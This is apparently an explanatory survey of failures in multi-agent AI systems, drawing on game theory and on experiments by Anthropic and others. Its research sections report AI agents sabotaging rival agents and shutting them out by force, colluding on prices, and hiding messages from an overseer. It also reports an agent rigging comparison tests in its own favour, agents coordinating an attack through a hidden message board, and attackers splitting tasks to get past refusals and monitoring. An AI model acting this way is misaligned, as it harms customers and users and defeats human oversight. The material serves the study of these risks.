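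Telling the agents which teams to form, or making one of them chief executive, made little difference. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiments, objects that this chief executive had no real power, because it couldn't cancel work or control a budget. The result therefore shows only that a job title in a prompt isn't enough, not that central control fails.

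Agents coordinate more easily when they don't depend on one another's work. In another Anthropic experiment without people, 45 agents shared a forum while they searched 15 software projects for security flaws. Groups running Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, while agents working separately in assigned places found 21. The groups also processed about four times as much text, and roughly half of their discoveries were outside the assigned places. Within those places, the two methods cost about the same per flaw. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so the groups' main advantage may have been their freedom to choose where to search.

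### Conflict

Now suppose two agents have orders to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. Each can insist on its own version or stop and ask the people who gave the orders. The payoffs are again invented.

| | Second agent insists | Second agent stops |
|---|---|---|
| First agent insists | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| First agent stops | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

Unlike Ana's and Ben's assistants, these agents have no single choice that is always better for them. An agent does best to insist if the other will stop, and to stop if the other will insist. If each expects the other to give way, both insist and get nothing.

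The game has an equilibrium in which each agent chooses at random. If an agent's opponent insists with probability $p$, insisting earns the agent $3(1-p)$ on average and stopping earns $p + 2(1-p)$. The two are equal when $p$ is one half, so in this equilibrium the agents clash a quarter of the time and average 1.5 each, although each would get 2 if both always stopped and asked.

Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome that isn't Pareto-optimal in a game where the players' goals partly differ. The definition covers wars, lawsuits and overfished lakes. In the table, only the outcome in which both agents insist counts as conflict. If one agent quickly forces the other out and gets 3, that may look aggressive, but it isn't conflict under this definition because the loser can't do better without the winner doing worse.

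Agents often end up in conflict because they can't make believable promises or don't know what the other side would accept. An agent that demands more gets a better deal if the other accepts, but runs a greater risk of refusal. Two agents can therefore make incompatible demands even when some compromise would suit both. Hammond and colleagues point out that greater intelligence doesn't remove the incentive to demand more.

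They also cite two simulations with only AI agents. In GovSim, even the most advanced of 15 models sustained the shared resource in only 54% of cases. In a study by Rivera and colleagues, agents ran eight simulated countries, and all five models tested showed some escalation, even from a neutral start.

Anthropic set up a more practical conflict, in which three copies of the same model had to convert one program to three different languages on a shared computer. None of them knew about the others at first. Anthropic carried out 120 runs with each of six Claude models, observing each run for four hours. With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another.

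Anthropic classified runs by how they ended. In a truce, all the agents agreed on a solution. In an ending by force, one agent shut the others out, and in a withdrawal, all but one refused to continue. Some runs never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. The agents had worked out that their rivals had conflicting orders and weren't hostile. In many successful runs, they apologised, repaired the damage and asked a human to step in.

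The older models did far worse. Business Insider, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Discovers AI Agents Given Conflicting Instructions Soon Tried to Sabotage Each Other* (2026), reports that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 settled about 60% of their runs by force. Dozens more runs ended without a settlement, so truces and withdrawals were fairly rare. Anthropic attributes this to the models' failure to consider what the other agents wanted.

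Better models didn't consistently behave better. According to *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a reader's summary of the charts, Sonnet 5 had the second-highest share of truces, behind Mythos 5 but ahead of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic groups with Mythos 5. Agents running on both Mythos models also often shut out their rivals before making peace. A run in which an agent did this and later reversed it still counted as a truce, so the 98% truce figure describes only how the runs ended. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks aren't necessarily better at coordinating, and may resort to force sooner.

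*The Agents Called a Truce* adds that the researchers deliberately gave the agents incompatible orders and full control of the shared computer. Those conditions rarely occur together in ordinary use. Anthropic says that something it saw in real use inspired the experiment, but gives no details. The shares therefore describe what happens after such a conflict begins and can't be used to estimate how often conflicts occur. They also come only from groups of identical Claude agents, with no human colleague who might have noticed the problem early.

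### Collusion

In a market, people usually want sellers to fail to cooperate. Suppose two sellers each pay $10 per unit for the same product. Every day, 100 customers each buy one unit from the cheaper seller, as long as it charges no more than $18. If the prices are equal, each seller gets half the customers. The table shows the sellers' daily profits in dollars at two possible prices.

| | Second seller charges $18 | Second seller charges $17 |
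|---|---|---|
| First seller charges $18 | 400, 400 | 0, 700 |
| First seller charges $17 | 700, 0 | 350, 350 |

Charging $17 earns a seller more whatever the other seller does. Once both charge $17, each would earn more by charging $16 for the same reason, and so on down to $12. At that price each seller earns $100, and another one-dollar cut would double a seller's sales but halve its profit per sale, so neither gains by cutting further. The sellers are in a social dilemma that benefits their customers, who pay lower prices.

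The sellers can escape by paying attention to what happens the next day. Suppose each responds to any price cut by charging $12 from then on. A seller that stays at $18 earns $400 a day, while one that undercuts earns $700 once and $100 a day afterwards. If a seller values each day's profit at $\delta$ times the previous day's, staying at $18 is at least as good when

$$\frac{400}{1-\delta} \;\geq\; 700 + \frac{100\,\delta}{1-\delta}$$

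This holds whenever $\delta$ is at least one half, a condition that a program that changes prices every day easily meets. The sellers only have to see each other's prices and expect the response. Economists call this tacit collusion, as opposed to explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate.

Collusion is harder to sustain with more sellers. With eight, each would earn only $100 a day at $18 but could still make $700 by undercutting the rest. Competition would then push the price down to $11, where each seller earns $12.50, so $\delta$ would have to be at least 0.87 for collusion to last.

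With two sellers, the customers spend $1,800 a day instead of $1,200, and the sellers gain the extra $600. Each agent does what its principal wants, and the agents coordinate perfectly, so the outcome would count as an improvement in a delegation game that includes only the principals' payoffs. As in Project Deal, the money is only transferred, so adding the customers to the average wouldn't reveal the harm unless the higher price put some people off buying.

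Pricing programs showed signs of collusion well before language models could trade. According to Hammond and colleagues, Calvano and colleagues found in 2020 that separate programs could learn to collude in simple simulated markets. The programs used reinforcement learning, adjusting their behaviour by trial and error to earn more. Because collusion was profitable, they could learn it without their designers intending it.

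German petrol stations, which began widely adopting pricing algorithms in 2017, provide evidence from a real market. The algorithms used past prices, information about competitors and the weather. According to Hammond and colleagues, a 2020 study by Assad and colleagues found that adoption raised margins by 9% in markets with more than one station and by 28% in markets with exactly two. The margin is the gap between the pump price and the regional wholesale price, so a 28% rise in a margin of 8 cents a litre would cost motorists about 2 cents more per litre.

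Higher margins alone don't prove collusion, because an algorithm might also raise them by predicting demand better. But the effect was larger in markets with two stations, which is consistent with collusion because collusion is easier with fewer sellers. Hammond and colleagues think the results strongly suggest that the algorithms had learned to collude.

In Anthropic's pricing games, three to eight Claude agents sold the same product, paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise their own profits. No people traded with them. When the agents could send private messages, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one pointed out that a price war would only hurt everyone's margin, and by the third round the agents had agreed on minimum prices. After Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public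 list of offers.

The private messages are clear evidence of collusion. The matching prices are weaker evidence, because sellers with the same costs would also arrive at the same price under fierce competition. Telling the two apart requires knowing how far the price was above the wholesale price, but Anthropic reports only that the prices matched, not how high they were. Still, the agents could have colluded tacitly, and Anthropic interprets their behaviour that way. If people used such agents in a real shop, human customers would pay the higher prices, and investigators would have no suspicious messages to find.

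Collusion can also defeat safety plans in which one AI system checks another. Hammond and colleagues describe a study in which one model had to hide a message in ordinary text so that a second model could read it but an equally capable overseer wouldn't notice. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%, while the much older GPT-2 showed no ability to do this. Models that shared background knowledge unavailable to the overseer succeeded more often. The researchers had asked for hidden messages, so the results measure ability rather than a tendency to conspire.

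### Events that fit more than one category

In several of Anthropic's runs, the conflict over the program ended in a truce that also looks like a failure. The Mythos 5 agents agreed to compare the program's speed in each language and keep the fastest version. The agent working in Rust favoured tests that would look neutral to the others but that Rust would probably win. The other two accepted defeat and dropped the tasks their users had given them.

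*The Agents Called a Truce* argues that the agents made peace at the expense of two of the three users. This was partly unavoidable, since only one language could win. The stronger complaint is that the agents cooperated to settle a question that the users should have decided, which comes close to collusion.

Whether the same behaviour counts as conflict or miscoordination also depends on who gave the orders. If three customers needed three different languages, the agents were in conflict. If one company gave all three orders by mistake, its agents had miscoordinated from its point of view, because it only wanted a working program.

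People may disagree about whether cooperation is desirable. Suppose the AI agents of several tenants in one building agree to refuse any rent increase. The tenants would probably call this cooperation, and the landlord would call it collusion. Game theory can't settle that dispute without a judgement, often a legal one, about whose interests deserve protection.

Hammond and colleagues assign none of the three failure modes to 5 of their 13 case studies, including the 2010 flash crash, because agents can also cause harm through incompetence or weak security. They also mention two simple pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other in 2011 until both priced a biology textbook at $24 million. The price was far above any competitive level, but presumably nobody paid it and neither seller gained. The taxonomy is therefore more useful for asking what each agent wanted and who needed it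 to cooperate than as a complete list of what can go wrong.

### When fixing one failure causes another

Private messages are an obvious remedy for miscoordination. For example, two cars that can communicate will clear a path for the ambulance. In Anthropic's pricing games, however, sellers used private messages to agree on a minimum price within three rounds. Removing the messages would make explicit collusion harder, but it would also leave the agents in the programming conflict with fewer ways to apologise and make peace.

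Developers face similar trade-offs in training. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) discusses a case in which OpenAI agents that were supposed to work independently during tests used a hidden message board to coordinate an attack on another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI believes that training its agents to work under an orchestrator, an agent that hands out tasks, had made them too willing to defer to other agents. Such deference is useful in a team with a legitimate goal. Anderson describes some of his conclusions as speculative, partly because OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for the tests and used models that were less likely to refuse cyber tasks.

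Training agents to stand up for themselves has its own dangers. Anderson reports that Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents and to run a business. In a simulated competition between AI-run businesses, Claude lied, threatened rivals, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds. These behaviours disappeared in Opus 4.8, but Anthropic had left out both kinds of training, so the result does not show which was responsible. The cartels are a particular problem for the taxonomy, because training meant to protect Claude from other agents seems to have encouraged it to join them against customers.

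Developers could instead reward each agent for its own contribution to a group's work. Anderson expects this to discourage honest teamwork, since an agent could gain by exaggerating what it had done or by hiding its work so that others couldn't take the credit. Adding an AI monitor may only teach the agents to be subtler, as long as the behaviour still earns a reward. Developers also have to decide what the monitor should look for, because one that rewards any agreement will reward a price-fixing deal as readily as an agreement to let an ambulance through.

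## Similar agents and the spread of errors

Large failures can grow from ordinary mistakes that benefit nobody, as well as from agents pursuing their goals through conflict or collusion. Many agents may make the same mistake at once because they share a model, data or surroundings, which is called correlated failure. Or one agent may make a mistake and pass it on to other agents or to people who rely on that agent.

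### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose that each of $n$ agents fails with probability $p$ on a given day. The average share of agents that fail is $p$, however similar they are. Similarity changes how far a particular day can depart from that average. If $r$ is the correlation between the failures of any two agents, the variance of the failing share is

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)r]}{n}$$

If each of $n = 1{,}000$ agents has a chance $p = 1\%$ of failing on a given day, ten fail on an average day. If they fail independently, the correlation $r$ between their failures is 0 and the standard deviation of the failing share is about 0.3 percentage points, so more than 20 failures in a day are rare. If $r$ is 0.3, the standard deviation is about 5.5 points, several times the average share of 1%. Adding agents would barely reduce it, because the variance approaches $r\,p(1-p)$ rather than zero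 as $n$ grows. The failing share varies as much as it would with $n/[1+(n-1)r]$ independent agents, or about 3.3 here.

The correlation doesn't determine how many agents fail on the worst day. The figures above fit a group in which all 1,000 agents fail together on about one day in 330 and about seven fail on a typical other day. They also fit a group in which, on about one day in 31, each agent has a 31% chance of failing, and on other days none fail. In that group, about 300 agents fail on the worst days. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that, for three or more models, correlations between pairs can't establish how often all of them fail at once, so that rate has to be measured directly.

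### Agents that make the same choice

Copies of one model can make very similar choices even when they are free to choose differently. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch (a separate line of work on the code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked agents to build something impressive, over half chose either a program that renders images by tracing light or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could talk to one another.

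Another group, also without people, had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. Similarity may not fully explain this. Asking more often presumably helps whoever does it, so quite different agents could have ended up in the same social dilemma, although some agents in a varied group might have held back.

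*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports an experiment that also included people. Every day, each player chose one of two identical roads, and the journey took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes multiplied by the share of players on that road. An even split gave everyone a 60-minute journey. When 50 copies of a small GPT model were told which road had been less crowded the day before, their journeys averaged 64 minutes. With an added warning that many drivers were likely to switch to that road, about 96% of the agents chose the other one, and the average rose to 95 minutes.

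This wasn't a Nash equilibrium, because with 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, any of the 47 could have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone. The agents rarely switched, and none of the ten populations escaped this imbalance within 100 rounds. Six groups of 20 people who received the same warning stayed close to an even split. In mixed groups, people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents and 5 people, the people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80. Outside the laboratory, however, each agent would be choosing a road for a person, who would then have the longer journey.

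### Whether different models err differently

Different models often make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of using models from several companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84% of the time, while the best single model was right 91%.

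Three studies from 2026 report correlations that can be used in the formula. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million rough numerical estimates from 15 openly available models. Chen tested 15 current models on exam-style questions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two answers was better.

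| Task | Correlation, same model | Correlation, different models |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating quantities | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| Answering exam-style questions | 0.80 | 0.38–0.46 |
| Judging answers | – | 0.56 |

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 provide about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies were about as correlated as those from a single company. Combining six leading models with five weaker ones gave the equivalent of 3.8 independent judges, but the majority verdict of all 11 was slightly less accurate than that of the three strong judges in the table (91.5% compared with 93.3%), so variety can reduce accuracy somewhat.

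Chen also looked for questions that every model in a pool of 67 got wrong. There were 17 among 330 mathematics problems. Among 79 science questions, there were none in multiple-choice form, but 10 when the models had to write their own answers. Multiple-choice tests may therefore hide the risk of models failing together.

The consequences can affect people who never use the models. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these rejections may be justified, since an applicant who is unsuited to the job is unsuited at every firm. But a suitable applicant whom the models rank too low also has little chance of an interview at any of the firms.

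Forecasters' errors can be highly correlated even if the forecasters share no misconception about any particular question. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports that the errors of three older models correlated at 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Each error was the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0), and all forecasters share the outcome, so two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič avoid this problem by showing how much correlation limits the benefit of averaging. Averaging the estimates of 30 copies of a model reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%, because the estimates were mostly scattered around the same wrong number.

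### How an error travels

Errors can also spread among agents that would not have made them on their own. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) adapts a model of infectious disease to groups of language-model agents. Write $\mathbf{s}(t)$ for the list of the agents' probabilities of holding a false belief in round $t$. While few agents hold it,

$$\mathbf{s}(t+1) \approx \big((1-\delta)I + \beta A\big)\,\mathbf{s}(t)$$

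The matrix $A$ records who reads whose messages, and the identity matrix $I$ carries over what each agent already believed. An agent adopts the error from a mistaken contact with probability $\beta$ per round and drops it with probability $\delta$. If every agent exchanges messages with ten others, the number of mistaken agents is multiplied each round by $1-\delta+10\beta$. When $\delta$ is 0.3, a $\beta$ of 0.02 gives a multiplier of 0.9 and the error dies out, while a $\beta$ of 0.04 gives a multiplier of 1.1 and the error spreads.

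Epidemiologists describe the same boundary with $R_0$, the number of others that one case infects before it recovers. Here it is $10\beta/\delta$, or 0.67 in the first example and 1.33 in the second. If $R_0$ is below 1, a single mistake eventually affects $1/(1-R_0)$ agents on average, counting the agent that made it, which is three agents in the first example. A mistake can reach a large part of the group if $R_0$ is above 1, though it may still die out by chance. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applies this threshold to agents that start to misbehave, and notes that a shared file can infect agents that never talk to one another.

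Agents that are only a little more gullible can therefore turn a contained mistake into a widespread one. The pattern of connections matters too. In *From Spark to Fire*, errors took over quickly where agents were densely connected or all communicated through a hub, and built up more slowly in decentralised groups. Cutting connections only partly solves the problem, because corrections travel along them too. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) examines when a network can be connected well enough to be reliable while staying below the epidemic threshold.

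In these models, one mistaken contact can be enough to mislead an agent. A threshold model instead assumes that an agent changes its behaviour only when a certain share of its contacts have done so. With a threshold of one quarter, an agent with four contacts changes after one of them does, while an agent with 20 contacts changes only after five do. On a sparse network, a cascade can grow from a very small start only if many agents will change after a single contact does.

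Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, measured how agents respond to their contacts. They built networks of 1,000 copies of a small model, with no people, and told each agent how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post. No fixed number or share of contacts explained when agents shared a post. An agent almost never shared a post when 2 of its 10 contacts had, but when 20 of 100 had, it did so with a probability between 20% and 94%, depending on the post.

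A post's content affected sharing most among agents with few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post supporting everyone's right to own a gun, the agent shared it 82% of the time. Agents in the same position shared each of the three other posts at most 23% of the time. On the sparsest network, the gun post spread from 1.6% of the agents to 73%, and no other post made a similar jump. On the two denser networks, a post had to start with roughly 6% to 21% of the agents to reach at least half of them.

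The responses of single agents predicted these cascades well, so developers could anticipate some group failures by testing one agent, provided they vary how many contacts it has. However, the agents had no memory and were instructed to maximise engagement, so the percentages probably don't apply to other agents.

### Committed minorities

A few agents that refuse to change their behaviour can also shift the rest of the group. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied this in groups of only AI agents. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name from a list, gaining 100 points if the names matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five interactions and didn't know that it belonged to a larger group.

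Groups of 24 agents nevertheless settled on one name, usually within 15 rounds. They also favoured particular names that individual agents did not. In one case, agents with no memory chose between Q and M about equally, but groups tended to agree on M. Testing only an agent's first answer would not have revealed this bias, which came from how agents reacted to failure. After failing once with each name, an agent chose M with probability 0.55 or 0.85, depending on the order of the failures. An unbiased agent would have treated the two names alike.

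Once a group had agreed on a name, Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other one. The share of such agents needed to convert the whole group ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the name. The lowest figure comes from groups of 48, so one such agent was apparently enough. With one model, groups abandoned the weaker convention without any of these agents. Experiments with people support a threshold of about 25%, but these results give no reason to expect the same figure for AI agents, let alone for groups that mix people and AI agents.

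Critics objected that the models might have known the game from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that groups developed biases which single agents lacked, and that the tipping points matched earlier theory and human experiments. The bias is the better argument, because a model that had memorised the literature could also reproduce the expected tipping points, but the standard theory predicts no favourites among equally good names. The experiments are limited because they used four models from 2023 and 2024 and paired agents at random. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites work in which the minority needed to tip a convention also depended on how groups met.

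### Whom to believe

An agent could resist bad information by trusting others less, but it would also miss good information. Anthropic tested both sides of this problem without human participants. In its unreliable-informant test, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent had no warning that this might happen. The reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted honest scouts' reports. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

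In the hidden-profile test, agents do better with the opposite response. Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates. They all know the same three points in favour of the first candidate, and each also knows a different point in favour of the second. Each agent therefore prefers the first candidate, but together they know four points in favour of the second. They will find the better candidate only if each agent mentions the point that only it knows and the others believe it.

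Anthropic ran 400 episodes of this kind with each model. Groups of four Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time, while groups running on other models chose it 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The groups had the necessary information but failed to use it, as human groups often do in such experiments.

If agents ignored whoever disagrees with the majority, they would expose the lying scout, but they would also silence an agent with a decisive private fact. They therefore have to judge each source by whether it has been right before, whether it gains from being believed, and whether anyone else could have known the same thing. Contradiction by two witnesses to the same event is good evidence that a source is lying, but silence from those who weren't there is not.

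More discussion among similar agents doesn't necessarily make their answers more accurate. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let copies of a model see one another's estimates and revise their own, three rounds reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged. An observer who saw only the final answers could therefore mistake their close agreement for accuracy.

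### The flash crash

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 involved people and algorithms much simpler than language models. According to a joint report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a fund company used a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

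High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts and soon began trading them with one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. This trading counted as volume, so the fund's program sold faster even though few new buyers had arrived. As prices fell, many other firms' systems paused automatically so that people could check what was happening, which removed more buyers. An automatic rule of the exchange then stopped trading in the futures for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

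How much of the fall this one order explains is still disputed, but according to the regulators, an error spread through prices and many firms reacted in similar ways. The selling program followed its instructions, and each pause was a sensible precaution for the firm that made it. People were involved throughout, but they could not assess the situation as fast as the programs changed it.

### How alike deployed agents will be

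Most of the evidence on copying and conformity comes from identical agents with nearly identical instructions. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and come from different companies. The road experiment gives this some support. Claude Haiku and Gemini agents reacted to the warning in the same direction as the GPT agents but didn't settle on one road. Mixing models also improves reliability in software, although *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study in which the gain was less than half of what it would have been if the models had failed independently.

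The correlations in the table may also overstate the everyday risk, because researchers gave every model the same questions. An agent booking a hotel and another checking an invoice won't usually fail together, even if they share a weakness. The danger is greatest when the same thing reaches all the agents at once, such as a faulty update, a sudden fall in prices or a public warning. $r$ could then be close to 0 on most days but high during such an event, and an estimate from ordinary days would miss the increase.

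Giving identical agents different information can sometimes provide the variety that their models lack. Ezaki and colleagues repeated the road game with 20 identical agents and varied how many received the warning, while the rest received the previous day's travel times. The average journey took 71 minutes when no agents were warned, 95 minutes when all 20 were, and 65 minutes when only five were.

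## Groups that behave differently from their members

When identical agents all take the same road, the group fails because each member makes the same mistake. A group can also do harm when no member does anything wrong. Suppose a company has three AI agents prepare an advertisement. The first interviews ten customers, seven of whom complain, and accurately reports all ten answers. The second follows its instructions to pick the three most enthusiastic quotations. The third sees only those quotations and truthfully writes that customers said them. No agent has lied, but readers will wrongly conclude that most customers like the product. A single agent doing the whole job would at least have known about the complaints.

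Engineers call a property compositional if a system has it whenever all its parts do. Literal truthfulness is compositional in this example because the advertisement consists of the agents' sentences, so if no agent writes a false sentence, the advertisement contains none. But it can still mislead people through what it leaves out, which the third agent couldn't judge.

Anderson argues that many properties that matter for safety, including the absence of dangerous abilities, don't carry over from a group's members to the group. Hammond and colleagues compare this to termites, which can build a mound together although one termite probably can't. They treat new abilities and new goals as separate risks, because a group might acquire either without the other.

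People can exploit the problem. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude to divide a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks, which other copies of Claude then carried out. Anderson reports that this got past both the model's refusals and Anthropic's monitoring. In the advertising example nobody intends to deceive, and the ordinary division of work is enough to cause the problem.

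### A consultancy and a software team

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested whether dividing up work has this effect in practice. They gave 12 business tasks both to single agents and to teams of agents running on the same model. The teams included no people.

Ten of the tasks went to a simulated consultancy. Each was based on a case in which a US federal agency had acted against a company or person, such as Countrywide Financial, which paid $335 million over discriminatory lending. The agents had roles such as research director, cost analyst or web-search intern, and communicated by email. One of them wrote the final proposal. The single agent received a list of the same roles and had to imagine the discussion before writing its own proposal.

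Seven AI models from different companies graded the proposals on business value and ethics. Business value covered how original and practical a proposal was, how much money it would make or save, and how quickly. For ethics, the models used eight criteria adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. Shen and colleagues therefore measured whether the agents kept to their developer's rules, and do not claim to have measured ethics more broadly.

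In the other two tasks, a project manager divided up a programming job and coding agents reviewed one another's work. One team had to recommend 50 news articles. The researchers measured business value by total views and ethics by the share of false articles, which tended to attract more views. The other team had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one, and the researchers compared the average cost with the share of sepsis cases missed.

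The table shows how much higher or lower the teams scored than single agents, on scales from 0 to 1, with two versions of Claude.

| Task | Opus 4.1: business | Opus 4.1: ethics | Opus 4.5: business | Opus 4.5: ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (ten tasks) | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

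With Opus 4.1, the single agent and the team behaved very differently in the consultancy. One client was a bank that earned most from poorer customers who kept extending their loans. The single agent refused to target them and suggested products to help customers build a credit history. The team proposed concentrating on postcodes with household incomes below $45,000 and offering automatic refinancing. It also recommended keeping records to help defend the strategy against regulators.

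Single agents refused more often than teams, and a refusal earned close to full marks for ethics. But excluding refusals only reduced the gap in ethics scores by about 22%, from 2.92 points to 2.27 on the original seven-point scale. Human raters, who didn't know which proposals came from teams, also found the teams' proposals less ethical, giving them an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for single agents. The AI graders gave the same proposals 0.42 and 0.85. Each of these 74 proposals had only one human rater, who was not an ethicist, so this check supports the direction of the difference more than its size.

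The business scores in the consultancy are harder to trust. The researchers told graders to penalise proposals that replaced the client's problem with a more ethical one, so the same decision could lower an agent's business score and raise its ethics score. Graders also had to judge how much value a proposal would create within three months, which leaves out a fine several years later. The software tasks don't have these problems because the researchers scored them by running the finished programs. The differences there were smaller but in the same direction.

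"Less aligned" in the title means further from the developer's rules. The team did more than the single agent to give a client the higher loan profits it asked for. If the client is the principal, the team might score higher on individual alignment. The models that lied about die rolls likewise did what their users wanted.

### Why the teams did worse

Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages and found that those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, rarely considered ethics. Agents with broader roles sometimes objected, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. Some agents added warnings or legal precautions to a harmful plan that a single agent would have rejected. Their training to be helpful may explain this, since it could make them accommodate one another as well as people.

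Reviews didn't reliably help either. In one news task, an agent asked a reviewer to approve a method that favoured false articles. The reviewer had designed a more balanced method itself but approved the proposal without mentioning the contradiction. Shen and colleagues suggest that a reviewer can make things worse if every agent assumes someone else is responsible for ethics. Agents can also use their peers' behaviour to justify misconduct, as when the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 cited what their peers were doing as a reason to continue.

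Another news team promised in its documentation to limit misinformation, but its program ranked articles higher the more likely they were to be false. Of its recommendations, 88% were false and they attracted 4.1 million views, compared with 20% and 2.7 million for a single agent. This may have been a mistake. A formula that puts probable falsehoods first would make sense for choosing articles to fact-check, and someone may have used it for the wrong list. If so, the team failed to coordinate and gained the extra views by accident, which is a different problem from agents knowingly choosing views over accuracy.

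These explanations come from reading transcripts, so they remain hypotheses. A direct test would give every agent the whole brief, or guarantee that objections reach the final author, and measure whether the gap shrinks. The paper's introduction mentions experiments in which simple reviews failed to close the gap, but doesn't report their results. Shen and colleagues varied the consultancy's structure across 90 versions with 3 to 16 agents. Hierarchies and flat teams produced broadly similar results, while the share of agents instructed to ignore ethics mattered much more.

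The gap between single agents and teams also depended on the model. With Opus 4.5, it almost disappeared in the consultancy and the sepsis task. In the news task, single agents and teams both became more ethical by about 0.21, so the gap stayed the same. Better training of individual agents can therefore improve teams without making them as safe as their members.

Results for the other three models were mixed. Shen and colleagues report similarly large gaps for Claude Sonnet 4, although their more detailed results show clearly lower ethics scores mainly when the agents were told to ignore ethics. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams. GPT-5-mini's teams were less effective than single agents because members often failed to send emails or formatted them incorrectly. As Shen and colleagues acknowledge, not every AI organisation is less ethical than a single agent. All five models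 date from 2025, so the gap may differ for current ones. The study gives good reason to test teams separately, but it doesn't show how a team with human members would behave. A person might insist on an answer to an ignored objection, or might trust the reviewers and stop checking.

### Agents that would wait if they were alone

The members of Shen and colleagues' teams followed their developer's rules imperfectly. A mathematical result about corrigibility (an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off) shows that a group can also fail when every member meets an exact definition of safety.

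In 2017 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the off-switch game to explain why an agent might want human oversight. In the game, an agent can act, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. Suppose it thinks an action is equally likely to be worth 3 or −1, both to itself and to the person. Acting immediately is worth 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits, a person who knows the true value will approve the action when it is worth 3 and stop it when it is worth −1. Waiting is therefore worth 1.5 on average, so the agent's uncertainty gives it a reason to wait.

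A real person sometimes makes the wrong choice. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, assume that the person approves an action worth $u$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{u/\beta}}{e^{u/\beta}+1}$$

The larger $\beta$ is, the closer the person comes to deciding by a coin toss. If the agent's beliefs about $u$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it is willing to wait exactly when

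$$|\mu| \leq \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

An agent is therefore less willing to wait if it is confident or expects the person to make many mistakes. With $\sigma$ and $\beta$ both equal to 1, the agent waits when $\mu$ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

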